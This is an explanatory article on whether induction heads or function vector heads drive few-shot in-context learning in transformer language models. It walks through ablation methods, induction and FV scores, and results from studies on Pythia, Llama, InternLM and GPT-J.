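# Induction heads and function vector heads: which of them drives few-shot in-context learning in language models

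## What is few-shot in-context learning, and how can one tell which parts of a model produce it?

Few-shot in-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task given a few worked examples in its prompt. The user writes some inputs with their correct outputs, then a new input, and the model continues the text with an answer. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change, so nothing carries over to the next prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces the ability to GPT-2 and notes that it became a popular topic with GPT-3, because people could get translation, question-answering or arithmetic out of one model just by changing the prompt.

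The model uses the same weights for all these tasks, so something in the network must identify the task from the examples. Finding it requires a rough understanding of how the network works, a way to measure in-context learning, and a way to test what each part of the network contributes.

### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments (the models of Olsson and colleagues split "The Dursleys" into four). At each position, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 nats. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

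Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture in a way that most later work on this topic has adopted. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors, and a final step turns the last one into probabilities. The layers don't overwrite the vectors; they add to them. The running sum for each token is its residual stream, and every part of the network communicates with later parts by adding to it and reading from it. At layer $\ell$ the vector is

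$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token's vector separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number $j$ in that layer.

An attention head carries information from one token to another. For each token up to the current one, it computes a "value" vector from that token's residual stream. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors, using attention weights that add up to one and set how much each token contributes. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate sets of weights determine which tokens a head attends to and what it adds to the residual stream, so two heads can attend to the same word and add different information about it.

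Pythia 6.9B, an open model that appears often in this literature, has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Researchers concentrate on heads rather than MLPs because only heads move information between token positions. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about the task from the earlier examples has to reach that position through attention heads. MLPs may still do much of the computation once it arrives.

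### Two small tasks

Here is a prompt with two examples and a query:

> Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:

The right continuation is "Cairo". The model has to pick up the relation from the pairs (Beijing helps, since China's largest city is Shanghai), and it has to supply a word that stands nowhere in the prompt. That word can only come from what the weights retained from training. Now a second prompt:

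> lamp river coat: river, bread window horse: window, glove piano cloud:

The right continuation is "piano", the second word of the list. The model can copy it from the prompt without knowing anything about pianos. But the prompt holds eight other words that the model could copy, and only the examples indicate that it should choose the second one in the new list.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) call tasks of the first type abstractive and tasks of the second type extractive. The distinction is a bit blurry, because they count labelling film reviews as "positive" or "negative" as an abstractive task, yet with only two labels the right one will usually have appeared in the examples already. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that a model can get some of these tasks right by matching the labels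 in the context, so they also test with prompts in which no example has the target answer.

In either case, a researcher gives the model several pairs, often ten, and checks whether its most probable next token is the right answer (or the first token of the answer, if it has several). The share of correct answers is the few-shot accuracy. It should be compared with a baseline, since guessing at random from a list of three words gives the right answer a third of the time. Todd and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, generally rises with the number of examples and on many tasks levels off after a few.

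### Two measurements under one name

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two things, as Olsson and colleagues noted in 2022. One is few-shot accuracy. The other, which doesn't involve tasks, is how much a model's loss falls from earlier to later positions in a long text, such as an encyclopedia article or a file of code. Later tokens are on average easier to predict because the model has more text to go on, so the fall in loss measures how much it gains from that text.

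Olsson and colleagues chose the second meaning. It is more general, and the result doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks. They acknowledged, however, that a fall in average loss doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. To get a single number, they compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. Their texts were 512 tokens long, so the 500th is near the end, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear. They called the choice somewhat arbitrary but reported that other positions led to the same conclusions.

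Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, renamed this quantity the token-loss difference, to keep it apart from few-shot accuracy. They define it as

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the loss at token $t$, averaged over many texts. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.10 at position 50 and 0.15 at position 500. The losses are 2.30 and 1.90, and the difference is about 0.4 nats. A value of zero would mean that the 450 extra tokens had brought no benefit. The invented example is close to real values: Olsson and colleagues measured less than 0.15 nats very early in training and roughly 0.4 from then on, in models of many sizes.

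The 2022 paper formally defines the "in-context learning score" as $L_{500} - L_{50}$, so the model in the example would score −0.4, and a lower score is better. Another passage in the same paper reverses the subtraction. Anyone comparing figures across studies has to check which order each one uses.

The token-loss difference doesn't change if a model improves equally at both positions, and it can even increase when the model gets worse. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found that disabling most heads other than induction heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning. Their explanation is that the model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of the language or the context, so damaging its ability to use general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute.

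The token-loss difference and few-shot task performance need not agree. Olsson and colleagues reasonably guessed that the token-loss difference is a broader measure of the same phenomenon and that, on average, it tracks task performance. But a surname that recurs in a novel makes late tokens easier to predict without helping a model name the capital of Egypt. Şahin and colleagues argue that the token-loss difference mostly reflects gains from copying repeated text. If so, a head could matter a lot for one measurement and hardly at all for the other.

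### Removing heads

To see what a head contributes to either measurement, researchers disable it and run the model again, which is called ablation. This is easy because each head's output is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so one can replace that term without editing the others.

The crudest replacement for a head's output is a vector of zeros. Olsson and colleagues used this method, called zero ablation, and compared it loosely to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene to learn its function. For their reported results, they first ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head zeroed and all the others forced to attend exactly as before, so the ablation could change only the information those heads carried.

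Replacing a head's output with zeros can lower accuracy even if the head carries no information about the task. Suppose a head adds almost the same vector to every token, whatever the text. Later layers were trained with that vector present, so removing it gives them inputs unlike any they received in training, and accuracy may well drop. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility themselves for models with MLPs, where an ablation may "break" neurons by shifting their usual input.

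Mean ablation avoids much of the problem. It replaces the head's output with its average output, which keeps the constant part and removes only the part that varies with the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt used it as their main method, averaging over their task dataset, and found that their results held up when they instead used zeros or the output of another randomly chosen head. To remove information about the task, the average has to include prompts from different tasks. An average over country-capital prompts alone would preserve what the head normally outputs for that task, and the method for building function vectors relies on this.

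Removing many heads is likely to hurt a model's performance whichever heads they are, so the standard control is to remove the same number of random heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at a time, and 20% of Pythia 6.9B is about 205 heads. Suppose accuracy drops from 60% to 35% when a researcher removes the 205 heads that score highest on some property, and from 60% to 40% when the researcher removes 205 random heads instead. The property can then account for only five points of the 25-point drop. Depth could still confound the comparison, because the heads of interest tend to sit in certain layers and a random sample comes from all of them. To check for this, Yin and Steinhardt also drew random heads from one chosen layer at a time, using other layers only when that layer had no heads left.

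### When the rest of the network compensates

A drop much larger than the random control's is fairly clear evidence that the intact model relied on those heads. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the heads may have contributed little or other parts of the network may have compensated for their loss.

Ablating one head at a time can understate a head's importance. If two heads do similar work, removing either one may change little, and Olsson and colleagues warned that this could affect their own ablations. The rest of the model can also appear to compensate actively for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed during factual recall, another attention layer had a larger effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this kind of compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of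 text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and a small, noticeable change in the output remained. Ablation therefore tends to underestimate the effects of these heads but can still detect them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that "repair" is the wrong picture, because nothing switches on. On their account some later components push against an earlier one all the time, in the intact model too, and removing the earlier one merely releases the push. They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and they set the strength $\lambda$ of that signal by hand: 1 is normal, 0 means no signal, and −1 means the signal for the opposite answer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component to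 the verdict came close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so they supported the verdict more (or opposed it less) as the signal weakened. A component that waits for a failure and then steps in would give a bend, not a line.

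If they are right, zero ablation and mean ablation do the same thing with different values of $\lambda$, and the value each produces varies from prompt to prompt. Two studies that used different methods may therefore have removed different amounts of the signal. It is unclear how much this matters for few-shot learning, because the main experiments tested single neurons and similarly small parts on a task with no examples in the prompt. Seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small did behave the same way on another task.

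Removing dozens of heads at once, as Yin and Steinhardt do, makes it harder for one head to compensate for the loss of another. Heads outside the removed group may still compensate, so a finding that some kind of head "doesn't matter" deserves more suspicion than a finding that it does.

### The dispute

Two kinds of attention head might produce few-shot in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's probability. The examples in a prompt demonstrate a task, and a function vector (FV) head writes part of a compact representation of that task into the residual stream. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models, which they defined as the fall in loss over a long text. They offered "preliminary and indirect evidence"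 for this hypothesis, and their ablations covered only small models. Many later writers used it to explain few-shot learning as well. Yin and Steinhardt then ablated both kinds of head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on FV heads, especially in the larger models.

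## What is an induction head, and why was it credited with in-context learning?

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021, in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. In models this small, one can work out from the weights what each head computes. When a sequence contains A B and later A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. The name comes from inductive reasoning, in which one expects a pattern to continue because it held before. The rule works for any A and B, even in meaningless strings of tokens, so it differs from a memorised table of which words tend to follow which.

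### The circuit, step by step

Olsson and colleagues used the opening of the first Harry Potter novel as a test text. It mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. At the later "Mrs", an induction head should make "D", the first token of "Dursley", more likely.

An attention head computes a query from the current token's residual stream and a key from the stream of every token up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that token gets. An induction head has to attend to "D" because of the token before it, "Mrs". But in the first layer, the residual stream at "D" contains only "D", so its key can't indicate that "Mrs" came before. A single head therefore can't make the match, which is why one-layer transformers don't form induction heads.

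Two heads in different layers can do this together. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The stream at "D" then records, in separate parts of the vector, that this token is "D" and that the previous one was "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, computes its keys from the information about the previous token. When the model reaches the later "Mrs", the query there matches the key at "D", and the head attends to "D". Researchers call this step prefix matching.

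The head then copies "D". The value vector at "D" encodes the token's identity, and the head's output matrix transforms this vector and adds the result to the residual stream at the later "Mrs". This raises the logit of "D", the raw score that the model's final step converts into a probability. If $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, an ideal induction head at position $i$ attends to the positions where $t_{j-1} = t_i$ and raises the logit of $t_j$.

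GPT-2 seems to have a second way of getting the same result. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and that the induction head then attends to the position after it.

The simple matching rule captures only part of what a real induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a test of this in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer models without MLPs, his team replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the head's effect on loss this preserved, taking the full effect to be the change in loss from removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the effect. For the induction head, exact A B ... A matching (with attention to the first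 token as a default) preserved about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens preserved another 10%, which left about a quarter of the effect unexplained even in a very small model.

### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens, because nobody can yet identify the circuit from the weights of a large model with MLPs. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head could get the right answer by attending to any word that plausibly comes next.

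The induction score measures the first property. In the simplest case, a sequence of $n$ different random tokens appears twice, at positions 1 to $n$ and $n+1$ to $2n$. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The token that followed the earlier copy of token $i$ is at position $i-n+1$, so

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

In the sequence A B C A B C, $n = 3$. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention from the second A on the first B, 0.8 from the second B on the first C, and 0.7 from the second C on the second A (the token after the first C), its score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8. A head that always attends to the previous token would score zero.

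In practice the sequences are longer. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times, so most tokens have several earlier copies, and the score includes attention to the token after each one. (They once describe these in their methods as the tokens that "preceded" the earlier copy, but by their own definition the score counts attention to the tokens that followed it.) On 50 tokens repeated four times, a head that spread its attention evenly would score below 0.02.

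The induction score measures only where a head attends, so a high score doesn't show that the head copies. Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high induction scores but negative copying scores, meaning they attended to the expected token but lowered its logit. These heads aren't induction heads by the full definition, but a study that ranks heads by induction score alone would include them.

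### The 2022 hypothesis

Exact copying can't be the whole of in-context learning. In the country-capital prompt, "Cairo" doesn't appear anywhere, so there is nothing to copy. The hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues therefore covers a looser version of the rule, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one:

$$[A^*][B^*]\dots[A] \rightarrow [B], \qquad A^* \approx A,\; B^* \approx B$$

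"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads "might constitute the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context ..." in large models. The paper described its whole case for this claim as circumstantial. The case rests on six lines of evidence from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. The last column of the table gives the paper's own rating of how well each line supports the claim.

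| Line of evidence | Kind of evidence | Models | Rating for large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training | Correlational | All sizes, up to 13 billion parameters | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Causal, through the architecture | One and two layers | Weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Up to six layers | None given |
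| Some induction heads translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | 13 billion parameters | Plausibility only |
| The known circuit ought to help and could generalise | Argument from the mechanism | Two layers, no MLPs | None given |
| Small and large models look alike on these measures | Analogy | All sizes | Analogy only |

### The sudden rise and the bump

The first evidence comes from tracking models during training. Olsson and colleagues saved up to 200 checkpoints of each small model and measured every head's induction score at each one. Early in training, no head has a high score. Then, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, several heads acquire one within a short time. For a large model, this is perhaps 1% or 2% of the way through training. In the same window, the token-loss difference rises by more than three quarters of its final value.

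The loss curve also has a bump in this window. A model's loss normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly, but here it falls faster again for a while before the usual slowdown resumes. This is the only such bump in training. The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so learning a skill like arithmetic would hardly change it. But repetition is very common in ordinary text, so a model that learns to exploit it improves on a large share of tokens.

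Predictions for individual tokens fit this account. In the Harry Potter passage, the model becomes much better at predicting "leys" at the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. It becomes worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs", so the model now predicts "D", as an induction head would. One-layer models never form induction heads, and they show neither the bump nor much in-context learning.

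None of this establishes that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggested that both may appear because the model learns to combine heads across layers, which makes several mechanisms possible, including induction heads. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising. A scheduled change in the training settings seems an unlikely cause, although the gradual increase of the learning rate in the small models ended at 1.5 billion tokens, and those models changed between 1 and 3 billion. Small models trained only on books went through the same transition.

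After the window, the token-loss difference barely changes, and it is nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict text better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the comparison of tokens 50 and 500 doesn't capture. I wouldn't expect a two-layer model to match a 13-billion-parameter one at few-shot tasks, so the token-loss difference probably misses much of what few-shot learning involves.

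### From correlation to intervention

To get beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. They let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. With these "smeared" keys, the key at "D" contains information about "Mrs" without any help from a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and they did. In two-layer models, the improvement came earlier than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump in small models. But the modified models had only one or two layers, so the result doesn't rule out other mechanisms in larger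 models.

The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads one at a time showed that they account for almost all the in-context learning, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads account for most of it, because MLPs and heads can interact. Removing one induction head in the six-layer model had the opposite effect.

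"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports head ablations only for its small models, so its causal evidence covers only models with up to six layers. Ablating the large models would have required much more compute. Each ablation takes more compute in a larger model and there are more heads to ablate, so the total grows faster than model size, roughly as $N^{1.33}$ for $N$ parameters. The experiment also tested every head on 10,000 texts at each checkpoint.

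### What induction heads do in a large model

For large models, Olsson and colleagues gave examples. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, they found heads that passed both tests on random tokens and also did more than literal copying. One of these heads attended to the right word across English, French and German versions of a sentence, even though the word order differed. Its induction score was 0.85 but its copying score was only 0.20, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output further before it becomes a prediction.

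Another head did something close to few-shot learning. The prompt listed pairs of words, each followed by a number: a month and an animal got 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. At the colon before each number, the head put about 65% of its attention on the right positions in earlier lines of the same category, and it often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. Attention spread evenly across the lines would have put only about a quarter there. But the head's attention was observed without an ablation, so it is unclear whether the head supplied the answer or the model got it elsewhere.

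The circuit gives some reason to expect such behaviour, because an induction head works like a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar earlier case and reuses its outcome. If earlier layers have already turned "cat" and "dog" into similar vectors, matching on those vectors would find similar words instead of identical ones. Olsson and colleagues thought this likely but couldn't reverse engineer the heads in question.

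The last argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that small and large models look alike on all the paper's measurements, so the mechanism is probably the same in both. The paper acknowledges the main weakness of this argument. A large model has many more heads, and other heads that depend on earlier layers may form during the same transition and together contribute more than induction heads do. The later debate is largely about one such alternative.

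### Important heads in a 66-billion-parameter model

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) measured how important each attention head was to a range of tasks in OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, and pruned the heads accordingly. According to the summary in Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), up to 70% of the heads could be removed with little loss of performance. Much the same heads were important whatever the task or the number of examples. These heads only partly overlapped with those that had high induction scores, and the study didn't test the effect of removing induction heads as a group. It therefore suggests that a minority of heads accounts for most of the model's performance on these tasks, but doesn't establish that they are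 induction heads.

### Removing induction heads in Llama and InternLM

In a paper in the Findings of NAACL 2025, Crosbie and Shutova ran that missing experiment on two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference. Their study is the most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning.

They ranked all heads by induction score and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. In Llama, only around 3% of heads scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest score was 0.98. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with an average, and took the averages over ordinary English sentences from many genres so that the replacement carried no information about the task. As a control, they removed the same number of random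 heads from the same layers.

Half of their tasks were abstract patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In Repetition, the model has to label four letters "Foo" if they repeat a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. Recursion uses sequences like V D D D, and Centre-embedding uses five letters, such as X B V B X. The word tasks use pairs of categories. A fruit and an animal ("grape shark") might be "Foo", while a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier") is "Bar". If the query is "mango shark", none of the examples pair "mango" with an animal, so the model has to recognise the categories. A harder version mixes the four categories in all combinations and uses four labels.

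The model's answer is the label it gives the highest probability. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy with two labels and 25% with four. The results below are percentages for ten examples, or twenty when there are four labels.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
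| Llama, fruit/furniture, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, fruit/furniture, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM, Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, Centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |
| InternLM, fruit/furniture, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM, fruit/furniture, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

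In Llama, removing the top 1% of heads, about ten, lowered accuracy on Repetition by 31.6 points, while removing random heads in the same layers lowered it by 5.4. Removing the top 3% brought Llama close to guessing on all the letter tasks. InternLM's accuracy fell less, and removing 3% instead of 1% made little difference on its letter tasks. Llama's accuracy on Repetition without the top 1% was almost the same, at 59.5%, when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros instead of averages.

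These are large effects from very few heads, and I find it hard to attribute them to general damage to the model. But every correct answer was one of a handful of labels already in the prompt, so the model could always produce it by copying. Induction heads should do best on tasks of this kind.

### Ordinary language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also used seven standard classification datasets, including SST-2 (is a film review positive or negative?), SUBJ (does a sentence express an opinion?) and ETHOS (does a comment contain hate speech?). A model can often do these tasks without examples, so they measured its accuracy with ten examples minus its accuracy with none. They dropped the datasets on which the intact model gained nothing from examples, which left six for Llama.

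On SUBJ, Llama's accuracy rose from 52.6% without examples to 74.7% with ten. Removing the top 1% of heads left zero-shot accuracy almost unchanged but lowered ten-shot accuracy to 60.7%, which shrank the gain by 64%. Removing random heads shrank it by 12%. The reported reduction for SST-2 is 113%, but the examples had raised accuracy only from 92.4% to 94.6%, and the ablation brought it down to 92.5%. On the five datasets other than SUBJ, Llama's ten-shot accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. On ETHOS and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing random heads lowered it more than removing induction heads did.

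The effect grew when they replaced the meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar" but kept the same reviews and removed the same heads. Llama still scored 94.0% on SST-2 when intact, but it fell to 70.7% without the top 1% and only to 93.0% without random heads. The model can use what it already knows about sentiment when the labels are "Positive" and "Negative", but it has to learn what "Foo" and "Bar" mean from the examples. Induction heads seem to matter mainly when it has to learn the labels this way. The results varied across models. With "Foo" and "Bar", InternLM lost less than a point on SST-2 but fell from 80.1% to 61.7% on RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another.

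### Blocking attention instead of removing heads

A head with a high induction score may also do other things, which are lost when the head is removed. Crosbie and Shutova therefore tried attention knockout, which leaves the head in place but sets chosen attention weights to zero. In the word tasks, they stopped each token from attending to any token that came directly after an earlier token of its own category. For example, a fruit could not attend to the animals that followed earlier fruits, and a colon could not attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. In the letter tasks, they blocked only the labels, line breaks and colons.

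Blocking the induction pattern (knockout) in the top 1% of heads did about as much damage as removing those heads. On Repetition with ten examples, Llama scored 65.3% with the pattern blocked and 59.7% with the heads removed, while InternLM scored 72.1% and 73.4%. With 3% of heads, InternLM did much worse under knockout (61.2%) than under removal (72.5%). Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on the induction pattern. A simpler reason for part of the gap may be that attention weights add up to one, so a head that can't attend to the labels attends to something else and passes on irrelevant information. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with a neutral average.

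The knockout also doesn't show that these heads find the right label by prefix matching and copy it. It confirms only that they need to see the labels. At the final colon, it blocks attention to all the labels in the examples, so it would equally impair a head that used them to work out the task without copying one. Attention patterns give some support for matching and copying. In one of Llama's highest-scoring heads, the final colon attended mostly to labels, especially the right one. But Crosbie and Shutova looked at only five heads this way, and the pattern wasn't consistent across them.

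They acknowledge several limits. They identified induction heads by score rather than by tracing the circuit, they ran the knockout only on the abstract patterns, and ablating one kind of head can't show that no other kind matters. Comparing induction heads with random heads doesn't resolve this last problem, because a random sample will contain few heads of any other specialised kind. If some of the top-scoring heads also carry a representation of the task, removing them would lower accuracy for a reason that has little to do with copying. Yin and Steinhardt later tested this possibility directly.

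## What is a function vector, and how are the heads that carry it found?

If some heads carry a representation of the task, a researcher should be able to move it from one prompt to another. Two groups did this independently in October 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, moved the model's whole residual stream at one token. Todd and colleagues traced the task to a small set of attention heads and called the sum of those heads' average outputs a function vector.

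### Moving the whole residual stream

Hendel and colleagues used prompts in which an arrow separates each input from its output, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They suspected that the early layers infer the task from the examples and the later layers apply it to the query. To separate these steps, they needed a vector that encoded the task but not the real query, so they ended the prompt with a dummy query such as "Plum" and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer $L$. They then ran the model on a new prompt containing only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's residual stream at layer $L$ with the recorded one, which they called a task vector. That vector was the model's only source of information about the examples.

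They tested the procedure on 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, after choosing the best $L$ for each model on separate data. In every model the procedure kept about 80–90% of the normal few-shot accuracy, while the same models without examples or a task vector reached 10–20%. Results varied a lot between tasks. GPT-J scored 100% with the vector and 86% with the examples at naming the next letter of the alphabet, but 46% with the vector and 100% with the examples at converting letters to lower case.

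In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues kept one task's examples in the prompt but inserted another task's vector. When the examples asked for the past tense of a verb, the model answered correctly 96% of the time without an inserted vector. With the vector for "-ing" forms inserted, it gave the right "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it gave the right answer for the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, so these results are good evidence that those layers mostly use information already accumulated at the last token.

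The experiment can't show which heads are responsible, because the residual stream at the arrow contains everything the heads and MLPs of the first $L$ layers added there.

### Scoring each head

Todd and colleagues began in a similar way. They averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms, and added the average to prompts with no examples. At layer 12, this made the model produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a more effective vector, they looked for the heads that bring the task to the last token, using causal mediation analysis, a family of methods for measuring how much of an effect passes through one component. The procedure has four steps:

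1. Collect prompts that demonstrate a task and that the model answers correctly. For each head, average its output at the last token over these prompts. The queries differ, so information about any one query mostly averages out, and what the prompts have in common remains.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples of a prompt, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". Run the model and record the probability of the right answer, "Cairo".
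3. Run the same shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output at the last token with its average from the first step.
4. Subtract the first probability from the second. Average the difference over many shuffled prompts and tasks, and repeat for every head.

In symbols, let $\bar a^t$ be the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, $\tilde p$ a shuffled prompt, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ the probability that the model gives the right answer $y$. Then

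$$\text{FV score}(a) = \text{average over } t \text{ and } \tilde p \text{ of } \Big( f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y] \Big)$$

where $a := \bar a^t$ means that the average replaces the head's own output. Todd and colleagues call this the average indirect effect, and Yin and Steinhardt introduced the name "FV score".

Here is the calculation for two heads, with invented probabilities and one shuffled prompt for each of two tasks:

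| Task and right answer | No replacement | Average of head A inserted | Average of head B inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-capital, "Cairo" | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Antonym, "cold" | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Head A raises the two probabilities by 0.06 and 0.04, so its FV score is 0.05. Head B raises one by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01, so its score is zero.

The top head scored about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. No single head comes close to restoring a task. Because the score is an average over tasks, a head that matters for only one task gets a low score. However, Todd and colleagues found that mostly the same heads scored highest on different tasks.

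In GPT-J, the ten highest-scoring heads are mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the example labels, which are needed to identify what the examples have in common. Induction heads have a similar attention pattern, so Todd and colleagues also measured induction scores. Three of the ten heads had high scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56). Several others attended to labels in few-shot prompts but didn't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

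The choice of tasks affects the ranking of heads. Todd and colleagues computed GPT-J's scores on 18 abstractive tasks, while Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 37 abstractive and extractive tasks. This may be why Yin and Steinhardt report very low FV scores for Llama 2 7B, although Todd and colleagues found that its top head scored about as high as GPT-J's.

Other researchers have since applied the procedure to relations between objects in images (*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, 2025) and to prompts that convey the task by means other than lists of worked examples (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, 2025).

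### Building the vector and adding it to a new prompt

The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the top heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, but the averages differ. Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, because on most tasks further heads brought little improvement, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. The heads write to the residual stream in different layers, but their outputs all have the same length as the stream, so one can sum them and add the result at a single layer:

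$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + v_t$$

Suppose the new prompt is just "Egypt:", which gives no hint that the user wants a capital. The researcher adds the country-capital vector to the residual stream at the colon, after about a third of the layers. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher checks whether the most probable next token is "Cairo".

The main results come from six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating English to French, forming past tenses, and forming plurals. Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on prompts with no examples and on prompts with ten shuffled examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

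| Model and tasks | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | No examples | No examples and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 6 tasks | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion), 6 tasks | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
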